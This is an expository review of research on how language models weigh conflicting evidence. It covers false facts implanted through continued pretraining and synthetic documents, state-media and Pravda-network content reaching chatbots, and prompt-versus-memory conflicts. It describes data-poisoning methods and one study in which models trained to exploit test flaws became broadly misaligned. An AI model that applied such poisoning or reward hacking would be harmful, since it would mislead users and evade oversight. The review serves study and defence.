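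Copying would also affect claims that were never copied, because the models applied what they had learned about a source to new people. Suppose newspaper A is right 60% of the time and newspaper B 90%, but nine websites reprint A's political articles and only one reprints B's. A model that learned from this agreement would favor A. If the newspapers then gave different answers to a scientific question with two possible answers, the model would favor A's answer even if no website had reprinted either article, although the odds would be 6 to 1 that B was right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn of a similar danger from conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings, which can be so widespread that sources repeating them appear consistent with everything else.

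## Experiments that set later training text against earlier facts

In the experiments with tags and newspapers, models were trained on both sides of a contradiction during the same stage. A released model is more often trained on one side first, learning who runs a company or when a war ended during pretraining, and then on text that disagrees during continued pretraining. The later text may also repeat its claim thousands of times, and the claim may be anything from routine news to something absurd. Most experiments change recency, repetition and plausibility together, although a Bayesian would treat them differently.

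### When later text should win

The order of the evidence doesn't matter for a fact that can't change, because the product of the likelihood ratios is the same in any order. But when a fact can change, it may be right for one new report to outweigh many older ones that were correct when written.

Suppose a question has eleven possible answers and a reader is 99% sure of answer A, with the other ten equally likely. A new source reports B. The source is right 90% of the time, and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers. If the question is when a bridge opened, the correct answer doesn't change over time, and the reader should still consider A 11 times as likely as B. Now suppose the question is who runs a company that has a 15% chance of replacing its head each year, and the reader was 99% sure of A five years ago but hasn't checked since. The probability of A has fallen to about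 44% before the new report, and the report should make B about 11 times as likely as A.

Repeated copies should still count as one report. A claim's plausibility belongs in the prior odds, so it changes how much evidence is needed to accept the claim, but not how much weight each report should get.

### Mixtures of true and false statements

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested continued pretraining on facts that don't change, such as the atomic number of gold. They paired each true answer with a plausible false one (78 instead of 79) and produced texts giving each answer in the style of encyclopedias, news, forums, social media and academic prose. The full collection has about 700 texts per question. They then trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, only on texts about 52 of the questions.

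| False share of the training text | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract reports a figure of over 55% for all mixtures from 50% to 100%, but the models reached it only at 90% and above. Typically, another 25–35% of answers matched neither version. In the even mixture, between a third and a half of answers were therefore true, so pretraining had given the truth at most a modest advantage. Under the Bayesian rule, equal numbers of equally reliable statements cancel out, so the models should have kept their original answers. When all the new text was false, the models would have been right to change their answers only if the texts were independent, but the texts were hundreds of rewordings of one invented answer.

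The changes were often sudden and came after long plateaus. Part of this suddenness may come from the measure, which recorded only whether the true or the false answer was more probable, so a gradual shift in probability would also appear as a sudden switch. The changes were also partly reversible. Activation patching, which here replaced part of the model's internal activity with activity from a clean model, restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases.

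Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones. Similarly, *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that the best predictor of whether a model acquired or kept an update to its knowledge was how often the person or place had appeared in pretraining. Models barely learned updates about rare ones. A Bayesian would usually show the opposite pattern, since more earlier evidence makes a belief harder to change. The paper suggests that models represent rare subjects too poorly to support a lasting update.

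An earlier test, *CONFLICTBANK* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), used far more text. It continued the pretraining of three models on 1.06 billion tokens each, mixing original and conflicting texts at 2:1, 1:1 or 2:3. Even at 2:1, the rate of original answers fell by 41.5% for a Llama model and 37.6% for Mistral 7B, and it fell further as the share of conflicting text grew. If the 2:1 ratio had held for every fact, a model that matched its probabilities to the frequencies in this text and gave the most likely answer would have kept the original. But the ratio applied to the corpus as a whole and may not have held for each fact.

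Much of the conflicting text in that experiment was compatible with the original answer, so a careful reader would have kept that answer. Some of the text made claims about the future, such as Elon Musk running Google in 2035, and some described a different person with the same name. When Su and colleagues put the original evidence in the prompt, the models answered as well as before, so the training had changed what they recalled without harming their ability to use a document.

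### The same records in a different order

Experimenters have to hold repetition constant to isolate the effect of recency. Zhao and Zhu (2026) did this in *Specialists Learn Faster* with invented biographies. Each person appeared 1,000 times in records dated from 2000 to 2024, with a fixed birthday and an employer that changed. One group of models was trained on the records in chronological order, and another was trained on the same records shuffled.

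The shuffled models learned to answer questions about any year. The chronological models did best on whatever period they had just read and poorly on the others, even when the question gave the year. They went through the data five times, and the cycle repeated with each new pass, as the models became good at the early years again and lost accuracy on the later ones. Every record began with its date, so a reader could have seen that the early records were out of date.

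Zhao and Zhu explain this by what the training loss rewards. Let $V$ be the value of a fact (an employer, say), $Y$ the year, and $I$ the person and attribute. Within a stretch of training text, the most that a model can lower its loss on the value by using the year is

$$R = \mathrm{MI}(V; Y \mid I)$$

This conditional mutual information measures how much knowing the year helps predict the value once the person and attribute are known. In chronological text it is close to zero, because nearby records of a person usually list the same employer. A model can therefore predict well without connecting employers to years. In shuffled text, records from 2003 and 2021 can appear close together, and the model needs the year to tell them apart.

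Chronological models correctly answer an undated question about someone's current job as long as the newest records come last in training. Because they favor later training text regardless of when the events happened, an archive of old newspapers added at the end could displace current facts. The same tendency helped chronological models learn a new or corrected fact in 27–58% fewer training steps than shuffled ones. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) also reports that fresh data overwrite old values when each model in a series starts from its predecessor's weights.

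Later training can reverse a learned answer when it covers the same question, but training on other subjects can leave the answer in place. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on 1,000 statements of a false capital for each of several countries, such as Berlin for France. On direct questions, the models then preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. In one follow-up, after 2,048 further training updates on text that left out those countries, the number of prompts that drew a false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. When the same number of updates stated the true capitals instead, models preferred the truth in at least 96% of comparisons. These results don't show how few true statements would be enough to reverse an answer.

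Unrelated text can erase facts under other conditions. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a Qwen3 model twenty invented facts one after another. When they taught each fact by repeating one statement, the model afterwards answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. When they used 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46%. In a further test, what mattered was how they taught the later facts:

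| Training for the original fact | Ten later facts, repeated statements | Ten later facts, varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The later facts did not contradict the original one. So if a model stops giving true answers after training on a narrow set of false statements, the contradiction isn't necessarily the cause. Testing this requires a control group that receives equally narrow training without the contradiction.

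Models may not keep recency and repetition apart internally. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a record of training order in a model's activity. Retraining the model on an old set of aliases moved that set to the "recent" end of that order. Training on a set for fifteen passes instead of five also pushed it toward the recent end.

### Old answers that survive an update

A model can start giving a new answer without rejecting the old one. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to models from four families, then rewrote every training sentence with a new answer and continued training. The models gave the new answer when asked an open question, but when asked to check a proposed answer, they accepted both the new and the old.

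Accepting both answers is incoherent if only one can be true, but some of the invented facts named the cure for a disease, and a disease can have two cures. None of the new sentences stated that the old answer had become false. Real news reports often leave this out too, but a reader who knew that a company has one chief executive would infer it.

A model can also retain traces of a fact it can no longer use. O'Neill and colleagues looked at cases in which the model failed every question about an earlier fact after training on repeated statements. In these cases, the statement of the earlier fact still kept a median of 69% of its increase in log-probability from the original training.

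Correcting an answer doesn't necessarily repair decisions that depend on it. Tian and Rizoiu built a game in which a fixed program had to pick a country's capital from eight cards, using only the model's yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. When models had been trained on false capitals, the program picked those capitals in only 2.7–21.3% of games, even though the models preferred them almost every time on direct questions. In one version, the false statements replaced the true ones and a correction followed. The corrected model again preferred the true capitals but won only 10.8% of games, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that received the same correction without the false training won 88.4%. Corrected models won 82.7% when the false statements had appeared beside true ones, so the severe damage depended on whether the false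 statements had replaced the true ones.

Training on real misinformation also had effects that a direct question could miss. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on text that included 100 passages from misleading Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. These passages made up less than 2% of the text. The posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson, while the police had reported charges against 24 people over deliberately lit fires. Of the 36 summaries and briefings the models generated, 15 included a claim of arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure of 183, so a check for that number would have missed the other eight.

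Training on text that contradicts earlier facts may damage a model's unrelated knowledge. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) found that such updates destroyed unrelated facts in GPT-2 models. Tian and Rizoiu's controls suggest that narrow training can cause much of this damage even without contradictions. After training on false capitals, a nine-billion-parameter model scored 4.39 points lower than before on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Its score was only 0.31 points below that of a model trained on matching true statements.

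### Which implanted facts take hold

Slocum and colleagues tested plausibility more directly by fine-tuning a model on invented documents. They implanted 24 false claims, each with its own set of documents, and measured in three ways how deeply the model believed them. First, they tested whether the model used a claim in related work, such as writing code for a smart oven after learning that cakes bake at 450°F. Second, they tested whether it kept to the claim when challenged, including in a four-turn debate with another model. Third, they used linear probes to check whether the model's internal activity for the claim resembled its activity for true statements.

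| Kind of false claim | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's knowledge ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Took hold, and the strictest probe couldn't tell it from a truth |
| Earlier event | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Took hold, and the strictest probe missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually took hold, but the strictest probe could generally detect it |
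| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fragile under scrutiny and easier to detect |

A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability that the model gave to a false answer before this training predicted fairly well how deeply the training would implant the claim. The direction of this relationship agrees with the Bayesian rule, since a claim with lower initial odds should need more evidence.

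The effect of repetition is inconsistent with this. The model typically came to believe a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and its belief in the blatant claims kept growing with more. But a language model had written all the documents for each claim from one description of a world in which the claim was true, so the later documents should have added almost nothing to the first. Varying the wording added no evidence for a claim, yet it made the model better at applying the claim to indirectly related questions, with little effect on its direct answers.

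Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama model to rate how artificial 40 of the training documents looked. On most topics it rated them as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents that carried an explicit warning. Yet training on them still changed its answers. Machine-written text can be accurate, but a Bayesian who doubted its origin would have treated it as less reliable. After training, the models rated documents about their own implanted claim as more realistic, and for some of the more plausible claims, as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

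One kind of warning did keep a model from adopting a false claim. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the claim was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claim. They suggest that the model had learned the falsehood as part of a role. Next-token prediction can reward tying the claim to the instruction, because the instruction helps predict the false answers that follow.

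A model may also pass tests of belief even though new text hasn't replaced an old association. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) implanted in models the view that exploiting flaws in a test is acceptable behaviour. The models endorsed this view even when challenged, but later training to exploit such flaws still made them broadly misaligned.

### Beliefs from weights and beliefs from a prompt

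A prompt can also introduce a false claim without changing the model's weights. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, prompted models used false claims in related tasks but often abandoned them when another model argued against them. Models that had learned the claims from training documents usually defended them, and longer reasoning made little difference.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a model to believe false facts stated in its prompt. They fine-tuned it on documents about thousands of false facts, placing each fact in a marked section of the prompt before its document. They then put new false facts in that section and measured the belief rate, the share of answers that acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts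 and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

For comparison, Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 models on 10,000 documents about one false fact each. Training on documents and prompting gave similar results on many questions about a fact's consequences, but the results differed when a user challenged the model. In one test, the user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed. The models trained on the documents held to the fact more often than the prompted model, even after Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning to make the prompted model treat the fact as its own knowledge.

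Firmness under challenge measures how well an implanted belief holds, which is what these researchers wanted to know, but it doesn't measure how well the model reasons. If a user is twice as likely to object when a claim is false, an objection should halve the odds that the claim is true, however the model learned it. A model that defends a false claim because it has read thousands of copies of it is further from the Bayesian standard than one that gives the claim up.

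The belief rate also counts an answer as a failure if it mentions the prompt as the source of the fact. The original model almost always did this when it went along with a false fact. Remembering a claim's source is useful to someone weighing testimony, because they can trust the claim less if they later find evidence that the source is unreliable.

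## What released models show about conflicts in real training data

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote or chose the contradictory texts, so they knew how often each side appeared. Nobody controls that balance when a developer collects trillions of words from the web, and many developers don't publish the collection. A released model may repeat a false claim because the claim was common in its training text, because the model learned nothing about the subject and guessed, or because a later stage of training changed its answer. If the model can search the web, it may also have taken the claim from a page it had just found.

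Researchers can question a model to learn how often it gives each answer, and whether the answer changes with the wording, the language or the size of the model. To trace an answer to training text, they have to read or change that text. Open text collections make this possible, though not always exactly. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counts phrases in Dolma v1.7, a public collection, to estimate how often they appeared in the training data of the open model OLMo 2. It describes these rates as approximate because OLMo 2 was trained on a different mixture.

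### Documents that support the right answer

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used software to find the people, places and things named in several training collections. For a question about where Dante was born, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, had an accuracy of 25% on questions with ten such documents and above 55% on questions with 10,000.

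People who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, which suggests that questions about obscure subjects are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any of the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell substantially on questions that originally had many relevant documents but changed little on those with few, which the first model had mostly got wrong anyway. The documents therefore probably contributed to the first model's accuracy.

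This count leaves out documents that give a wrong answer. Suppose one question has 1,000 documents giving the right answer and 3,000 giving a wrong one, while a second has 50 right and five wrong. A frequency-matching model would give the right answer a probability of 25% on the first question and 91% on the second, even though the first has 20 times as many supporting documents. With no opposing documents, the probability should be 100% whether there are 10 supporting documents or 10,000, so BLOOM's improvement between those numbers mostly reflects whether a model learns a fact at all. The count is also rough. In a sample of 300 documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and a document denying that Dante was born in Florence would have counted as support.

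*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews how models lose or distort rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues also found that separately assembled collections have much the same gaps. They ranked questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five collections, and the rankings from any two collections had correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Models from different developers may therefore miss the same facts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

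### Counting both sides

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 118 million state media articles in FineWeb, a family of open collections for training language models. In its comparison of Russia and Ukraine, government-controlled Russian outlets had 215,984 English-language articles and Ukrainian ones had 4,066, a ratio of 53 to 1. In the countries' own languages, the ratio was less than 2 to 1. Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia annexed it.

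FineWeb would not expose a model to a 53-to-1 majority for the Russian account, because state media make up only 0.2–0.6% of the pages in each English crawl and other publishers also write about Crimea. Many of the articles are also repeats, because FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. Removing the duplicates between crawls too would leave 58 million of the 118 million articles.

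The balance of sources can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Between 2013 and 2025, the controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39% to 93%. Much of the final jump came after independent publishers started blocking web crawlers. Li, Haider and colleagues tested models' answers only after the models had retrieved these articles, so their counts don't show which account a model learned during training.

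*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) connected document counts to model answers more closely. The team collected about 730,000 Chinese articles that the state had scripted or selected, then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, another open collection, for documents that shared long passages with them. They found 3.1 million, which was 1.64% of the total but between 3% and 24% of the documents that named particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were on other sites, where the web address would not reveal the origin. A Bayesian would count all the copies of one script as a single report.

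Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state articles. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web text. This suggests that the models were trained on the articles. Messing, a co-author, later found substantially higher rates in newer models.

Waight and colleagues also continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023. After only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. The experiment shows that such text can change a model's answers, but it did not measure whether the answers were true.

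### Agreement with fact-checkers

In *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues at Google (2023) tested whether models side with reliable publishers on disputed claims. They collected 20,871 claims that certified fact-checking organisations had reviewed and used the 14,225 with a clear verdict of true or false. Each prompt included the date and country of the review and asked for a yes or no answer on whether the claim was true.

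Because 88% of these claims were false, a model could get 88% right by always answering no. Bashlovkina and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true claims that the model accepts and the share of false claims that it rejects. Always answering no scores 0.5. They tested three sizes of PaLM-2, Google's main model family in 2023:

| Model size | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
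|---|---|---|---|
| XXS | 5% | 96% | 0.51 |
| S | 67% | 77% | 0.72 |
| L | 83% | 77% | 0.80 |

All of the improvement with size came from accepting more true claims. The larger models rejected fewer false claims than the smallest one, which answered no to nearly everything. On plain accuracy, the smallest model would have scored about 85% and the largest about 78%.

A model may agree with fact-checkers without giving reliable sources more weight. The fact-checkers' verdict may have been the most common answer in the training text, or the fact-checks themselves may have been in it. Testing whether the model favors reliable sources would require claims on which reliable publishers were outnumbered in that text.

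For false claims, the wording of the request mattered more than model size. The S model rejected 77% of false claims when asked neutrally whether they were true, but only 10% when asked to write a short article about them. Adding the titles and snippets of ten search results raised its balanced accuracy only from 0.72 to 0.74.

### Facts that change and facts in dispute

Contradictory training text should be more common for some kinds of fact than for others. Augenstein describes DynamicQA, a 2024 dataset that tests this by separating static facts from temporal facts, which change, and disputable facts, which depend on viewpoint. Models were expected to have more intra-memory conflict about temporal and disputable facts.

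The researchers measured this conflict with semantic entropy. They drew several answers to the same question, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated how evenly the answers were spread across the groups. If every answer means the same thing, the entropy is zero. If half name one city and half name another, it is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). Like other tests for inconsistent answers, this measure doesn't distinguish conflicting sources from a lack of information.

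They then put a contradictory passage in the prompt and measured how far the model's answers shifted. Answers about static facts were the easiest to shift, and answers about temporal and disputable facts were harder. A fact's changeability predicted resistance to the passage more consistently than its subject's popularity did.

A Bayesian would usually do the opposite, because a contradictory new report is more plausible when the fact can change. Some of the difference may come from how the shift is measured, since a model that already gives the passage's answer a 40% probability has less room to shift than one that starts at 1%. Even so, a model that changes its answer on a settled fact because of one altered passage gives that passage too much weight.

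### The language of the question

A model's answer can also depend on the language of the question. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, translated 898 English questions about people, places and works into nine other languages. They asked each question three times, with no supporting text, and scored the most frequent answer. These are some of the results:

| Model | English | German | Afrikaans | Chinese | Bengali |
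|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.7% | 51.4% | 47.3% | 27.6% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9% | 58.7% | 54.1% | 40.1% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-80B | 53.8% | 47.8% | 45.7% | 34.6% | 22.0% |

The amount of training text in a language doesn't fully explain this, since far more text exists in Chinese than in Afrikaans. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models connect names across languages more easily when the languages share an alphabet. The questions also came from an English dataset, which may favour subjects that English and related languages cover well.

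A model that answers correctly in English and wrongly in Bengali may have learned two rival versions of the fact, or it may have learned only one, failed to retrieve it in Bengali, and guessed. To show that it learned a rival version, researchers would need to check whether the wrong answer was common in Bengali training text.

Waight and colleagues provide better evidence that the language of a prompt can affect which of several competing accounts a model gives. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions about China in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that nine human raters could compare them without knowing which was which. The raters judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose the answer from the Chinese prompt about half the time.

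Frequency matching would produce this result if a model used language as a clue to where a text came from. The Llama 2 experiment supports this explanation, because training on scripted Chinese articles affected answers in Chinese most. There are other possible causes. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region affects its training data, supported languages and moderation policies, which outsiders can't easily separate. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* examines the Chinese government's restrictions on developers in China, but these don't directly explain the behaviour of an American model such as GPT-3.5.

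The language in which someone asks a factual question is not evidence about the answer, so a Bayesian reasoner would give the same answer in any language.

### The Pravda network

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten leading chatbots. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots repeated false claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, 33% of the time. The network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The audit used 15 of its false claims, according to Shumlianskyi (2025), in *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that 33.5% of responses repeated the claim, 48.2% identified it as disinformation and 18.2% were inconclusive.

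Another NewsGuard audit tested 19 false claims from a different Russian network of 167 websites. According to BHRRC, a business and human rights organisation, 152 of the 570 responses stated the falsehood outright and 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, a combined rate of 31.75%.

Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the Pravda network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data". Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) attributed the result to training. The audit's repetition rate doesn't show which account is right.

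Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, argued that the cause was usually a data void, a topic on which reliable pages are scarce. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four instances of each chatbot in Britain and four in Switzerland. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

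| Questions | Number | Responses citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 3 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 14 |
| Very specific claims from Pravda stories | 5 | 20 |

The two audits used different questions and partly different chatbots, so the 5% and 33% do not measure the same thing. Alyukov and colleagues asked neutral yes-or-no questions, and they criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for using obscure ones designed to evade safety filters. PaLM-2 wrote articles about false claims when asked, which shows how much such choices can matter. Alyukov and colleagues also say that NewsGuard mixed responses that repeated false claims with responses that flagged them as disinformation, but The Decoder's breakdown separates the two.

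The data-void explanation fits the citations better than it fits the false answers. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations and Grok-2 the other six. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and never cited Pravda. Only four responses used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so the source of most of the false answers is unknown. Alyukov and colleagues consider guessing unlikely because different chatbots gave the same false answer to the same question. But chatbots that tend to say yes will often make the same mistake when the only choices are yes and no.

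The concentration on obscure topics doesn't rule out training as the cause either, because training text can also have data voids. If nearly all the documents about an alleged laboratory in Armenia come from Pravda, a frequency-matching model will learn Pravda's version. On a widely reported topic, other documents will outnumber Pravda's. As Alyukov and colleagues explain in an appendix, each chatbot's software determined whether to search the web, so their audit can't separate the effects of training from those of web search.

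A data void and a deliberate campaign can also occur together. Riddle, an online publication about Russia, argues that the two sets of findings are compatible, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes attempts to influence chatbots by targeting data voids. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not other outlets cover the subject. This is evidence about the network's intentions, but it doesn't show whether its claims reach users through a model's weights or through search.

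Several tests could separate the routes:

| Test | Expected result if the claim is in the weights | Expected result if search supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off web search | The model still repeats the claim | The model stops repeating it |
| Keep search on but remove pages that make the claim | The model still repeats the claim | The model stops repeating it |
| Keep search on and use claims first published after training ended | The model doesn't repeat them | The model repeats them |
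| Retrain an open model without documents that make the claim, with search off | The retrained model stops repeating it | Neither version repeats it |

Each test should also include invented claims that no website has published. If a chatbot accepts these claims as often as it accepts Pravda's, guessing or a tendency to agree would explain the result without either route. For the second and fourth tests, removing the network's own sites would not be enough, because its claims can also appear on other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia articles have cited Pravda, and developers often train models on Wikipedia.

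## Tests that set the prompt against what the model has learned

In these tests, the experimenter writes the whole prompt, so they don't need to know what a web search returned or what the training text contained. They first ask the model a question with nothing else in the prompt, which shows what it recalls from parametric memory. Then they repeat the question with a passage that contradicts the model's answer. The model may keep its original answer, switch to the one in the passage, or give a third.

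Many studies summarise the outcome as a memorization ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the model gives the original answer and $p_s$ is how often it gives the substitute. The ratio excludes all other answers, so 75% could mean that the model gave the original answer 75% of the time and the substitute 25% of the time, or that it gave the original 30% of the time, the substitute 10%, and something else the remaining 60%. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) adds that a low ratio may only mean that the model never learned the original answer. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found cases of this in *Memory vs. Context*, where the smaller models almost never gave a book's true author when the prompt named a false one, but couldn't name the author without the false claim either.

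### Two early results that seemed to disagree

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that answered a question and replaced every mention of the answer with another name. They found that models often ignored the altered passages. One passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but when asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. Models fine-tuned on a general set of questions kept the original answer up to 20% of the time, and models fine-tuned on questions about news did so up to 75% of the time. Larger models kept the original answer more often.

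Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found almost the opposite in eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. They asked each model for an answer and background supporting it, then had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting a different answer. One passage described Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, with a royal palace. When the prompt contained two passages contradicting the model's original answer and none supporting it, the memorization ratio was between 1.7% and 15.8% on questions about people, places and works.

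Xie and colleagues also tried Longpre and colleagues' name-swapping method on the same models, which often kept their original answers. They suggest that the swaps leave clues to the original answer. In their example, a passage calls London the capital of the USA but still says that it has the Washington Monument, which is evidence for Washington.

### An attempt to reconcile them

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that such studies measured different situations. If a model sees one document, the document's coherence matters most. If the conversation also contains the model's own answer, how well the model learned the fact matters most. If the instructions specify which source to use, they determine the outcome.

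To test this, Jeripity Venkata gave five models a single false sentence about each of 450 subjects, such as a wrong director for a film. In a second condition, the model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation. For a sample of 100 questions, the instructions told the model to use either only the document or its own knowledge. These are the rates at which the models followed the false sentence:

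| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

The instructions had by far the largest effect. The evidence about coherence is weaker because, as the paper acknowledges, Jeripity Venkata never varied it. Most models followed the false sentences almost every time, even though the sentences contained no supporting detail, so a document doesn't have to be elaborate to override memory. This result is still compatible with Xie and colleagues' explanation, because a bare sentence contains no leftover clues either.

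Fouilhé and colleagues compared a one-line false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens in 31 models. The passage raised the probability of the false answer in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points. However, some of this increase may not be due to coherence. In Pythia 2.8B, putting an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate of false answers from 29% to 93%. The same paragraph lowered the rate in the smallest Pythia models and often in other model families.

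Training may also explain part of the disagreement. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned their models with one retrieved passage per question, and they list passage quality among the factors that affected the results. If the passage didn't contain the answer, a model could only get the question right from memory. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that models trained with several passages per question rarely fell back on memory, with a memorization ratio below 3.6% on one question set and 8.5% on another. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to the amount of evidence in the prompt, but the models had also learned from better evidence. Like Longpre and colleagues' models, those of Kim and colleagues came to rely on memory after training on documents that were sometimes wrong.

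The effect of the model's own earlier answer is also hard to interpret. Jeripity Venkata put the false sentence after that answer and also told the model that a new source disagreed, so either change could have affected the result. A Bayesian reasoner would give the repeated answer no extra weight.

Xie and colleagues report a similar effect, which they call confirmation bias. With one passage for the model's original answer and one against it, the memorization ratio rose to between 43% and 65%. But two equally reliable, independent passages on opposite sides cancel out, so a Bayesian who was confident in the original answer would keep it nearly every time. However, the model itself had written the supporting passage. That passage added no evidence because it only repeated the model's memory, but nothing in the prompt showed this. So whether the models favoured their memory too much or too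 little depends on whether they should have recognised the passage as a copy.

### Following a text and judging what is true

Following a false passage counts as a success in some tests and a failure in others. Longpre and colleagues wanted models to give the substitute answer because they were studying systems meant to read a document and report what it contains. Xie and colleagues also told models to answer from the passage, but warned that the models' compliance showed how easily false information could deceive them.

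Following the supplied text is often the right thing to do. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) asked models to turn structured data into prose, a task in which they should not silently correct false entries. The data contained true, false and fictional facts about Czech and Slovak subjects. When another language model, Kimi K3, graded the results, the models scored only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale with false data than with true data. The gap was three to four times larger when DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview did the grading. *Task Matters* (2025) warns of this problem, because a grading model's own memory of the facts may influence its scores. It also found that contradictory passages did little harm on tasks that required little knowledge, but substantially lowered performance on tasks that required a lot.

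Many prompts leave it unclear what the user wants. Someone who writes that a certain person directed a film and then asks who directed it may be setting a reading exercise, checking a fact or supplying a correction. If the sentence is false, a model can still follow it without treating it as true. In Jeripity Venkata's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 always followed the sentence when the prompt was ambiguous, but less than 8% of the time when they were told to use their own knowledge. Their answers to the ambiguous prompt are therefore weak evidence of what they would give as the truth. However, the instruction to use their own knowledge also included a warning that the document might contain errors. Such a warning is a reason to trust the document less, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the source's reliability.

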